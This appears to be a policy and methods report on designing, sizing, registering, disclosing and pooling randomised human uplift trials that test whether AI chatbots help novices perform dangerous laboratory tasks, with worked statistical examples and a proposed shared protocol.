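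Researchers disagree more about whether to train participants. One expert said that a complete beginner may gain little from a chatbot but might succeed at the same task after six months of learning to use it. Most of the practitioners McCaslin and colleagues interviewed thought participants should have training or experience if a study aims to find the most a model can do. In a study of ordinary use, training would exaggerate the model's effect. Researchers who provide training should give it to both groups, because a lesson on prompting may also teach some biology.

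Training can also leave open how well users would do with AI after several years of practice. An expert complained that people conflate this with how well users do today. A trial measures current performance, while a company that releases a model needs to know about later performance. No standard can close this gap, but one could require researchers to say which of the two they are estimating.

### Keeping the model fixed

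A company can change its chatbot during a study without telling anyone, whereas a drug stays the same throughout a clinical trial. An expert planning a cybersecurity study noticed that a model had begun to refuse more requests although its name had not changed. If an update reaches only some participants, the groups no longer receive a consistent treatment. If it reaches everyone at once, the comparison between groups may still be valid, but it measures the effect of access to a changing service instead of one model.

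The standard should require researchers to use one version of the model throughout the study and to record its settings, tools and safeguards. Researchers can do this themselves with a downloadable model. With other models, they depend on the developer, which would have to guarantee that the version stays available. A version is less likely to become unavailable during a short study.

Restricting participants to one model makes the result easier to interpret but also makes it go out of date sooner. A real attacker would switch to a better model the day it came out, and could use several models to check one another's answers. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to test that model alone, but a government that wants to know what the public can do with AI may prefer to let participants choose which models to use. In that case, researchers should record who used which model and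 when, and decide in advance how to handle new releases.

The interface is also part of the treatment. Before their pilot, Romero-Severson and colleagues tried out the study with volunteers who used a version of ChatGPT with voice and video. Many found it distracting, and it often told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. The researchers switched to a text-based model for the pilot. A report that said only "participants had ChatGPT" would omit this difference.

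### Cheating, shared advice and expectations

The control group in a drug trial usually cannot obtain the drug, but control participants in an uplift study can use a chatbot at home or get help from a friend in the group with AI access. Researchers offer bonuses for success to imitate the motivation of a determined attacker, but the bonuses also give the control group a reason to cheat in these ways.

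Researchers can restrict devices and websites, as Active Site did. They can also keep the groups apart and monitor what everyone uses. Some experts also suggested an amnesty after the study, when participants could admit to breaking the rules without losing their pay. In a laboratory, people can affect one another even without talking, since one person's mistake may contaminate shared equipment.

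Even with these precautions, some participants will break the rules. Suppose AI raises the chance of success from 5% to 10%, but a fifth of the control group secretly uses it and a fifth of the AI group never does. The success rate will be 6% in the control group and 9% in the AI group, so the measured uplift will be three percentage points instead of five.

Some of the experts would remove participants who broke the rules. Under the 33 guidelines, the main analysis instead includes everyone, in the group to which they were assigned. This is safer because the people who break the rules are not a random selection. If they are the ones who struggle most, removing them from the control group leaves it unusually able and hides some of the uplift.

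Researchers can then estimate the effect of actually using AI by dividing the difference in success by the difference in use, which in the example gives 3 / (0.8 − 0.2) = 5 points. This works only if being in the AI group affects people's results solely through their use of AI.

That assumption may fail because participants know which group they are in. People without AI may become discouraged and try less hard, which would make the uplift look larger, or work harder to prove themselves, which would make it look smaller. Blind grading keeps graders from adding their own bias, but it does not prevent these changes in effort. Under the 33 guidelines, studies would also check that graders agree with one another. Removing names from written answers may not be enough to blind graders, since they can sometimes recognise a chatbot's style.

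Paskov and colleagues leave open whether participants' expectations about AI are a flaw in a study. A real attacker would also know that they had AI, and if that knowledge gave them the confidence to continue, it would be part of the danger. But in a study that compares the abilities of two models, expectations are a source of error. Researchers could at least ask participants before the trial how much they expect AI to help.

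### What counts as success

The 33 guidelines call for one main outcome, set before the study begins, and identical scoring for both groups. But several of the experts preferred to measure each part of a task. Romero-Severson and colleagues would record the number and type of mistakes at each stage, and consider observations of how people use AI as important as the scores.

A study can combine these approaches if researchers separate the outcome that tests their main claim from the outcomes that help explain it. An overall completion rate shows whether AI made a difference, and records of each step may show why. These records also keep the study useful if hardly anyone finishes.

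There is less agreement on how to express the effect. Vaccaro and colleagues favour the ratio of performance with AI to performance without it, because non-specialists can understand it and researchers can calculate it for any task. But ratios are comparable across tasks only if the scores have a meaningful zero. For example, adding ten points to everyone's score would change the ratio even though no one's performance had changed.

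Another problem is that the ratio becomes infinite when nobody in the control group succeeds and at least one person with AI does. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a warning that AI has made an impossible task possible, and recommend the highest level of scrutiny. In a small trial, this warning would often be false. Suppose each group has 55 people, and each person has a 1% chance of success with or without AI. The ratio would be infinite in about 24% of such trials, even though the model gave no help. Researchers should publish the number of successes in each group and the difference between the success rates alongside any ratio.

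### How many people a trial needs

Researchers have to accept two kinds of error. The significance level is the chance of finding a difference when there is none, and a trial's power is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. To compare success rates of p₀ without AI and p₁ with it, each group needs about

n = (a + b)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

people, where a depends on the significance level and b on the power.

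Suppose 5% of people can complete a task without AI, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 10%. At the usual significance level of 0.05, a is 1.96 and b is 0.84, so each group needs about 430 people. The 33 guidelines set a stricter level of 0.005 for new claims about what AI causes, because false findings could mislead a young field. This raises a to 2.81 and each group to about 730 people.

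Vaccaro and colleagues, by contrast, keep the significance level at 0.05 but want 95% power, because they consider missing a dangerous model worse than raising a false alarm.

| Rule | Significance level | Power | People per group to detect a rise from 5% to 10% | People per group to detect a rise from 5% to 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual convention | 0.05 | 80% | 430 | 46 |
| Stricter on false alarms | 0.005 | 80% | 730 | 78 |
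| Stricter on missed effects | 0.05 | 95% | 715 | 76 |

The median study in the interviews had 110 participants, or 55 per group if divided equally. A trial of that size would have about a 17% chance of detecting a rise in success from 5% to 10% at the usual significance level, and about a 4% chance at the stricter one. At the usual level, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise only if AI increased success from 5% to about 23%.

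Researchers need fewer participants if they score performance on a scale instead of recording only success or failure. To detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations with 80% power, they need about 100 people per group at the usual significance level and 170 at the stricter one. Both numbers are larger than the median study had, but a well-funded team could recruit that many.

A study needs more participants when some of them break the rules. If a fifth of each group does the opposite of what researchers asked, as in the earlier example, detecting the remaining three-point difference would take about 1,200 people per group at the usual level. Randomising whole classes or teams, which prevents members of different groups from sharing advice, also requires more people. With teams of 20 and a correlation of 0.05 between members' results, the trial would have to be nearly twice as large.

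Testing whether AI helps one type of person more than another takes roughly four times as many participants, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*. At the stricter level, that would mean nearly 6,000 people in the example, more than in any study from the interviews.

The number of participants an uplift study needs depends heavily on the smallest effect that researchers consider important. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a fivefold rise as an example, and a trial with fewer than 80 people per group could detect a rise in the success rate from 5% to 25%. But a trial designed to detect a fivefold rise could easily miss a model that doubles people's chances of success. Whether a doubling is acceptable depends on how many people might attempt the task and how much harm each success would do, so researchers cannot settle it with statistics.

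### The case against significance tests

Romero-Severson and colleagues would design uplift studies to collect detailed observations of how AI changes people's behaviour, rather than planning them around statistical power. They argue that people vary too much in ability and motivation, and outcomes are too hard to measure, for a single test to settle whether AI provides uplift. Such observations could also reveal where a safeguard would work. In their pilot, for example, they learned that wrong advice about equipment confused people in the AI group.

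The argument is strongest for very rare outcomes. If AI raised the chance of success tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, a trial would need more than 1,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. No laboratory study has come close to that size, so careful observation of a few dozen people may be the best evidence available.

Their rule for sample size shows the limits of this approach. They suggest dividing one by the chance that an attacker would give up after a failure, so a 1% chance would call for about 100 people with access to AI. The aim is to observe uplift that happens about 1% of the time, but if each of 100 people has a 1% chance of success, there is a 37% chance that none succeeds. Researchers would need about 300 people to be 95% sure of seeing at least one success.

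Romero-Severson and colleagues also assume that nobody currently needs a yes-or-no answer from uplift studies, which is doubtful because developers weigh such studies when they decide whether to add safeguards. Detailed observations can inform that decision, but unless researchers choose a comparison in advance, readers can find support in them for almost any conclusion. A good trial would collect the observations and also report the effect size with its margin of error.

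### Which mistake costs more

The two stricter rules need almost the same number of people, so the choice between them depends mainly on which error matters more. With about 730 people per group, a trial at the 0.005 level would miss a real rise from 5% to 10% about 20% of the time. If AI had no effect, the trial would falsely show a benefit about 0.25% of the time. At the 0.05 level, a trial of the same size would miss the rise about 5% of the time and falsely show a benefit about 2.5% of the time.

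Let q be the chance, before the trial, that the model really has the dangerous effect. Let M be the cost of missing it and F the cost of a false alarm. The looser level has the lower expected cost if

M / F > 0.15 × (1 − q) / q.

If q is 10%, the looser level is better whenever a miss is more than 1.35 times as harmful as a false alarm. If q is 1%, a miss has to be about 15 times as harmful. A false alarm about biological weapons might delay a release or restrict some legitimate research, but the developer can usually reverse that once it has better evidence, while nobody can reverse an attack. The looser level with high power therefore seems right for a decision about safeguards against mass-casualty weapons.

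For other questions the stricter level makes more sense. A school system that buys an AI tutor because of a false finding wastes money and perhaps a year of teaching, but if it misses a modest benefit, it can try again. The proposals conflict mainly because they are meant for different uses. A standard could require researchers to name the decision their study will inform, then justify their significance level and power by the harm each kind of mistake would do.

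Under either rule, failing to find an effect does not prove that a model is safe. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers who want to claim safety run an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any effect large enough to matter. If AI makes no difference and 5% of people succeed either way, a trial needs about 235 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out a rise of five percentage points or more with 95% confidence. A small trial cannot rule out such a rise even if every participant fails. If none of 55 people with AI succeeds, the true success rate with AI could still be as high as 5%.

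Testing several outcomes creates a similar conflict. If AI affects none of ten unrelated outcomes and researchers test each at the 0.05 level, they have a 40% chance of at least one false finding. A common correction, dividing the level by ten, removes most of that risk but reduces the power to detect a real effect from 80% to about 50%. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore prefer lenient corrections and would publish results both with and without them. Naming one main outcome in advance avoids most of the problem, because that outcome needs no correction.

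### Writing the plan down first

Preregistration means depositing a dated plan before collecting data. All the main proposals favour it in some form, except that Romero-Severson and colleagues do not discuss it. A useful plan covers the main outcome, the number of participants, the rules for excluding anyone and what to do if the model is updated. The 33 guidelines would add an explanation of how AI is supposed to help. Without one, a null result is hard to interpret, because the model may have given bad advice or participants may not have asked for any.

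If the study will inform a safety decision, the plan should also state what the developer will do in response to each possible result. STREAM already asks companies whether they registered their interpretations of possible results beforehand. Committing in advance matters more for uplift studies than for benchmarks, because repeating a trial to check a convenient interpretation is expensive.

Registering a study plan publicly may reveal which dangerous skills a government is worried about. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government institutes accept plans confidentially and review the methods before a trial starts. Researchers could then publish the date and a general description, and an institute could later confirm whether they had followed the plan. Researchers who register a plan can still report unexpected findings if they label them as exploratory.

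### What to disclose

Published accounts of uplift studies often omit basic facts. One expert asked about the studies in developers' model cards, "Did they have a day to do the task? A week?" Vaccaro and colleagues list nine tests of AI assistance with harmful tasks, by Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and others. Four of the nine have no published sample size, and only one has public data.

McCaslin and colleagues recommend that reports explain how researchers chose the task, recruited and trained participants, and prevented cheating. Reports should also name the models and state whether their safeguards were on. Under the 33 guidelines, reports should also disclose funding, including free access to a model from its developer, and any say a funder had over the design or publication.

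They also rank openness in four levels. At the first, researchers disclose what they did. At the second, they share data and materials. At the third, an independent party confirms that the materials are complete and genuine, and at the fourth, others repeat the analysis or the study. The higher levels matter because analysts often get different results from the same data. In a large test of published social science, 74% of reanalyses reached the same broad conclusion as the original study, but only 34% came close to its numbers.

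Researchers often cannot share materials from biosecurity studies publicly, but a government institute could still provide independent confirmation, much as STREAM allows for benchmarks. A company that supplies a model may also want control over publication. One expert found that researchers can negotiate a contractual right to publish, though this depends on how much the company needs them.

The simplest proposal may be the most useful. The 33 guidelines include a template sentence that names the people, the task, the AI access, the effect, the comparison and the period. For the Active Site trial, it would read roughly as follows:

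Over eight weeks in mid-2025, a study assigned 153 adults in Massachusetts with little laboratory experience to use either AI chatbots and the internet or the internet alone. The share who completed three core tasks was 1.4 percentage points lower in the chatbot group (95% confidence interval from about 9 points lower to 6 points higher).

Readers are unlikely to mistake that headline for a finding about experts or about models from 2026. A headline that doesn't fit the template probably claims more than the study found.

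### A model protocol

The protocol below combines these proposals and is meant for a trial that will inform a safety decision. No organisation has adopted it. A practice counts as agreed if at least two of the proposals recommend it and none opposes it.

| Part of the study | Points of agreement | Open choices |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Name the threat or decision and the people it concerns | Who decides which result triggers action |
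| Task | Use a safe substitute, consult specialists, run a small trial first, list the routes to harm it omits | Whole project or separate steps; how hard to make it |
| Control condition | State exactly what the control group may use and why | Internet only, an older model, or both; whether to test the model alone |
| Participants | Define the target group; record subject knowledge and AI experience | Novices or trained people; how much AI training to give |
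| Model | Record the version, settings, tools and safeguards | One fixed version or free choice; safeguards on or off |
| Separation of groups | Monitor AI use and report violations | How to restrict participants; whether a second analysis leaves out rule-breakers |
| Expectations | Hide the groups from graders | Whether the effect of expectations counts as uplift |
| Outcomes | Define measures in advance and record progress at each stage | Which outcome is the main one; whether to lead with a difference or a ratio |
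| Registration | Deposit a dated plan before collecting data | Public or confidential; who checks it |
| Analysis | Report the size of the effect with its margin of error | Smallest effect that matters; significance level and power; how much weight to give observations |
| Disclosure | Report methods, limitations and departures from the plan | Which details to withhold; who confirms them |

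## How uplift studies could be run and combined across organisations

A team that followed the model protocol would still have to write its own tasks, define its own control condition and hope that the developer didn't change the AI model. It would probably recruit too few people to detect a moderate effect. Several organisations could share this work and pool their results if they agreed on enough of the design beforehand.

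### What no single team can supply

Many teams write their own new tasks for each study. Experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues proposed that a consortium build shared task libraries, which would bring "huge economies of scale". Contributors would pay for specialists and trial runs, and would give up exclusive use of good tasks. The loss of exclusive use also keeps developers from sharing their private tests.

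Some of the material exists. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the 322-question Virology Capabilities Test and a set of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. Researchers can reuse such material, as Zhang and colleagues did when they took their novices' tasks from eight existing benchmarks. But these are mostly problems that people can solve at a desk. Nobody seems to have built a library of practical tasks, although Active Site published the pass marks for its laboratory tasks, so another team could adopt them.

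Agreeing on what control groups may use would cost little money, but a team that changed its control condition to match could no longer compare its new results directly with its old ones. Most biology studies already give the control group the internet without AI, but they have no common definition of what that includes. Active Site's control group could read discussion forums but not post in them, and another team might reasonably allow both. The Network could publish a definition, as it has published guidance on benchmarks.

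Only developers can guarantee that a model version will stay available. They would have to keep running a model that few customers still wanted and exempt it from updates, including safety updates. They could limit the risk by confining the old version to a secure research environment. Paskov and colleagues propose such guarantees. An eight-week guarantee would have covered Active Site's sessions, but a second laboratory repeating the trial a year later would need the same model. Researchers could check that a developer was keeping its promise by asking the model the same questions every week.

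Vaccaro and colleagues want government institutes to keep secure registries of uplift results from all developers, to spot trends across the industry. The institutes would pay for storage and reviewers, and developers would have to hand over results they might prefer to keep private. Researchers can already register their plans on public websites, as Active Site did, but no institute appears to run a confidential registry for uplift studies. Published results are a poor substitute because analysts need some measure of precision to pool them, and only two of the nine tests of harmful tasks in Vaccaro and colleagues' table have both an uplift ratio and a sample size.

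The last thing missing is an independent board to decide what is safe to publish. Active Site assembled one for its own trial. Its paper, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, lists ten advisers, and Hong and colleagues report that the board assessed the risks of publishing the paper and authorised it.

A permanent board could serve many studies and treat them consistently. Its main expense would be its members' time, which governments or foundations could pay for. Researchers would have to accept some delay. The board should also send every result it withholds to the registry, because otherwise the most worrying findings would be the most likely to be missing from any average.

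### How to pool the results

Suppose that study i finds an uplift of yᵢ with a standard error of sᵢ, which measures how much the result would vary by chance if researchers repeated the study. The usual method gives each study a weight of wᵢ = 1/sᵢ², so that precise studies count for more:

pooled uplift = Σwᵢyᵢ / Σwᵢ, with a standard error of 1/√(Σwᵢ).

This inverse-variance weighted mean assumes that every study estimates the same effect. If the true effects differ, a "random-effects" calculation accounts for their variance, called the between-study variance (τ²), by using weights of 1/(sᵢ² + τ²). This makes the weights more equal and the margin of error wider.

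Suppose three trials test the imaginary AI model from the earlier example, with which 30% of people succeed at a task. In the mismatched version, each trial uses a different control condition, and each result happens to equal the true uplift for that comparison. In the matched version, the control group in all three trials has only the internet. The true uplift is then 10 points, and the results of trials A and C are slightly off by chance.

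| Trial | People per group | Mismatched control | Uplift in points (standard error) | Uplift with internet-only control (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | Books | 20 (5.5) | 13 (6.1) |
| B | 100 | Internet | 10 (6.1) | 10 (6.1) |
| C | 400 | Older AI model | 3 (3.2) | 9 (3.0) |
| Weighted mean | | | 7.8 (2.5) | 9.8 (2.5) |

The 7.8-point average mostly reflects trial C, which has 62% of the weight. It does not measure the uplift over books, over the internet or over an older model. If trial A had had 400 people per group and trial C had had 100, the average would have been about 16 points, with the same AI model and the same three comparisons. This problem does not show up in the standard error, which is the same for both averages and makes them look equally trustworthy.

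The random-effects calculation at least provides a warning, because it puts τ at about 8 points and the average at about 10, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0 to 21. The average is close to the right answer for the internet only by coincidence. With matched controls, the interval runs from 5.0 to 14.7 points, somewhat narrower than the 3.1 to 14.9 from trial C alone.

Larger trials would not fix the mismatched average, because with k trials its standard error cannot fall below τ/√k, where τ is the between-study standard deviation. If τ is 8 points, it takes at least 16 trials to bring the standard error down to 2. *ALL-IN meta-analysis*, which describes a way to update a pooled result as each new trial arrives, notes that researchers need many trials just to estimate the between-study variance precisely.

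### Evidence from psychology and medicine

Studies with matched controls still differ in tasks, participants and sites. Psychologists have some evidence on which of these differences matter most, because they often have many laboratories repeat the same experiment. *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* analysed 70 sets of such replications and found that effect sizes varied comparatively little between the laboratories' populations. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Krefeld-Schwalb et al.*, acknowledge that most of the participants came from Western, educated and rich societies, so the variation worldwide may be larger.

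Changing the design had a much bigger effect. *Competition and moral behavior* tested one hypothesis with 45 experimental designs and assigned participants to them at random. Cochran's Q, a standard measure of the spread of results, was 181, when chance alone would have produced about 44. This implies that differences between the designs produced about three-quarters of the variation, and the share was nearly as high when the researchers analysed every design in the same way.

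Even small differences in method can affect a study's results. *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature* describes how Lewis and Frank repeated an experiment on learning categories and found an effect of 0.17 standard deviations, where the original study had found 1.49. They then ran four more replications, removing small differences from the original method, and the last one found 0.71. Similarly, in their 2024 pilot, government institutes closed most of a gap in scores by comparing their code.

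For uplift studies, this suggests agreeing on tasks and controls before deciding how many sites to use. The comparison is imperfect because many psychology experiments are short and need little equipment, whereas a laboratory trial may depend heavily on the site. The 45 designs also show the risk of making every study the same, since teams using a single design might all agree on an answer that another reasonable design would contradict.

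Medicine has a model that allows studies to vary somewhat, called prospective meta-analysis. Teams run separate trials but agree to pool them, and decide how, before anyone knows the results. *NeOProM* is the plan for one such project, on how much oxygen to give very premature babies. The doctors wanted to rule out a rise of four percentage points in death or serious disability, which would take more than 5,000 babies. The Australian trial, with about 1,200, could rule out only a difference of eight points. Halving the detectable difference takes about four times as many participants, so the plan was to pool five trials in five countries, with a target of 5,230 babies in total.

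Joint planning also makes outcomes easier to compare, because teams can still change what they collect. *Quantifying the advantages of conducting a prospective meta-analysis (PMA)* compared the outcomes that four trials on preventing obesity in young children had planned to measure before joining the meta-analysis with those they measured afterwards. The trials kept their different programmes and participants, which, according to the study, made the pooled result more widely applicable.

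These collaborations can be slow. The first of the oxygen trials began recruiting in April 2005, and results from the last were due in September 2013. An AI model would be long out of date by then. But most of that time was spent recruiting babies and following their development, which uplift studies don't need to do. Pooled projects can also start quickly. Researchers registered a sequential, prospective meta-analysis of COVID-19 in pregnancy on 28 May 2020, less than three months after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. Each site kept its own protocol and coordinated only the key outcomes with the others.

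### Three ways to organise the work

Organisations could pay jointly for one large trial, run the same protocol at several sites, or run separate trials with a common core.

| | One joint trial | Same protocol, several sites | Separate trials, common core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Long preparation, then one result | Faster recruitment, but every site must be ready | First result when any team finishes; pooled result later |
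| Cost | One set of fixed costs | Fixed costs at every site | Each team pays for its own trial, plus some coordination |
| Secrecy | Few people see the details | Sensitive details go to every site | Teams can keep some tasks secret and share totals |
| Ageing | All the results age together | The same, and late sites may want a newer model | Each trial can add a newer model, which complicates pooling |

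METR puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. Detecting a rise in success from 5% to 10% takes about 860 people, nearly six times as many as Active Site recruited. At the same cost per person, a trial of that size would cost about $10.7 million. A single trial would probably cost less, since most of the costs are fixed, according to METR, but six sites would each have to pay many of those fixed costs.

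A single joint trial therefore makes sense when governments need a precise answer to one important question and can keep the model fixed. Running the same protocol at several sites is harder to justify in studies of dangerous skills, because it costs more and spreads sensitive details more widely. Repeating a study this way would suit harmless subjects such as education or office work, where researchers want to know whether a result holds in other countries.

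For most purposes, separate trials with a common core seem best. They don't require a central organisation to control everyone's budget, and a team with secret tasks can still contribute. The core could be one control condition, one main outcome, the same questions about participants' experience with AI, and at least one shared task. Each trial could also give one group the same older model. Because the model would stay the same, better results from that group every year would mean that people had become better at using AI or that the participants had changed. This would work only if the developer kept the older model available.

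Funders could encourage a common core without waiting for an international agreement. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* (December 2025) lists a human uplift study by Nemesys Insights and a Morgan State University study comparing how people perform in cybersecurity with and without AI. A funder that supports two such projects can require both to record the same outcomes. Vaccaro and colleagues would also require grantees to register their studies and store their data securely.

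### Who could coordinate

A coordinator needs access to models, independence from their developers, funding, and staff with security clearances, and none of the obvious candidates has all four.

| Candidate | Access to models | Independence from developers | Money | Secret material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Network | Some members test unreleased models by agreement | High | Members' own budgets, which differ widely | Some members can handle it, but ten governments would have to agree on sharing |
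| Frontier Model Forum | Its members build the models | Low | Company contributions | Suited to companies' secrets |
| EU AI Office | Legal powers to request information and evaluate models | High | Public money, but few evaluators | Mainly commercial secrets; national security remains with member states |
| Independent research bodies | Depends on each developer | Varies with their funding | Grants and contracts | Some, such as RAND, do classified work |

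The Network has the most experience of joint testing, but not with human participants. It would be better suited to agreeing on definitions and a common core than to running trials.

The Frontier Model Forum has already paid for part of a large trial, which no other candidate in the table is known to have done. However, its members would be judging evidence about their own products, and it may have little more money to give. According to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the remaining money will go to narrowly scoped projects.

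The AI Office could require a developer to disclose an uplift study, but a developer that fears a fine has little reason to volunteer for a trial that might show its model is dangerous. The Office could reduce that fear by accepting a well-run shared trial as evidence that the developer had met its duty to evaluate.

Independent bodies are best placed to run the trials. METR thinks the main obstacle is a shortage of skilled people, especially people good at operations, rather than money. The Active Site trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work to prepare and run. A team that runs trials repeatedly should get faster, whereas a consortium that hired a new team each time would lose what the last one had learned. Active Site says it is committed to repeating its trial, and MATS's *Active Site*, which describes research fellowships with the group, mentions a new novice study in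 2026.

An independent body could run the trials, a government institute could keep the registry and the secret material, and developers could supply money and fixed model versions. The developers would have to pay into a common fund without choosing the tasks or approving publication. Two trials a year at Active Site's price would cost $3.8 million, or about $630,000 for each of six developers.

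Britain has set up something similar for another purpose. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced an independent non-profit with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly as computing, model credits and technical support. Its initial work will focus on detecting outbreaks and developing vaccines and treatments, so it isn't yet a candidate to run uplift trials. But it shows that a government can combine its own money with access to companies' models in an organisation that neither runs directly.

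### Are trials too slow for AI?

Better coordination will not help much if every result arrives too late. A company may have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, according to METR, while a serious trial takes months. Researchers can rerun a benchmark on the next model overnight, but they have to recruit new people to repeat a trial. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that repeating a full uplift study too often could halt the evaluation process.

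One of the experts in Paskov and colleagues' interviews suggested using staged releases. Companies often give a new product to some users before others, and if the order depends on something like server capacity, researchers can compare the early and late groups at little cost. Suppose people in the early group raise their success rate on a task from 50% to 60%, while the late group goes from 48% to 52% over the same weeks without the product. The estimated effect is the difference between the two gains, or 6 percentage points.

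This calculation assumes that both regions would otherwise have improved by the same amount. It fails if the company serves its most eager customers first, or if people in the late region switch to a rival's model. Staged releases could produce good evidence about programming, teaching or customer service, but almost none about biological weapons, because attacks are too rare to compare between regions and a company should not release a model it suspects is dangerous to find out.

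Reusing tasks and staff would shorten the preparation for each trial. Paskov and colleagues also report a suggestion to try out new tasks on AI agents first, which could expose faulty instructions before people take part. METR raises the possibility of a continuous trial, in which researchers keep recruiting participants and track how they perform as new models come out. The time needed would depend on the size of the effect. If 40 people joined each month, half of them in the control group, researchers would need just over two months to recruit enough people to detect a rise in success from 5% to 25%. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% would take nearly two years of recruitment, by which time participants would have used many different models.

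The most ambitious reply is to predict uplift from cheaper tests and use trials to check the predictions. METR proposes large trials about twice a year, with benchmarks for each model in between. Vaccaro and colleagues would estimate uplift U from a model's scores B₁ to Bₙ on n benchmarks:

U = β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ,

where earlier trials determine the weights β. Researchers would run a new trial as an occasional check, or when the predicted uplift passed a set limit.

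Benchmarks need this calibration. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties, yet novices who could use it in the Active Site trial gained no clear advantage. But two trials a year would give only ten results in five years, too few to estimate weights for many benchmarks. METR also notes that scores on many benchmarks rise and fall together, which makes it hard to tell which benchmark predicts uplift. A single combined score would be easier to calibrate, though it might miss a model that is unusually strong in one dangerous area.

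The benchmarks also become less useful over time. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks are no longer informative and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult ones. If a new model scores higher than any model in the earlier trials, the formula has to extrapolate, so it is least reliable for the highest-scoring models, which matter most.

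Data from individual participants may be a better foundation, because each trial provides many more observations. Rodriguez and colleagues have already begun this work with Active Site's transcripts. MATS describes plans to model how participants would have performed with a different AI model, and to build a simulated laboratory based on what happened to real participants. Researchers could run the simulation on each new model within its release schedule. They would need to check it against a trial not used to build it, since a simulation based on 2025 novices may not reflect what people with a much better model would try.

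METR limits its proposal to releases that a company can at least partly reverse. If a trial finds a danger three months after release, the company can tighten the safeguards on a model that runs on its own servers. It cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, so the trial of a downloadable model has to come before release.
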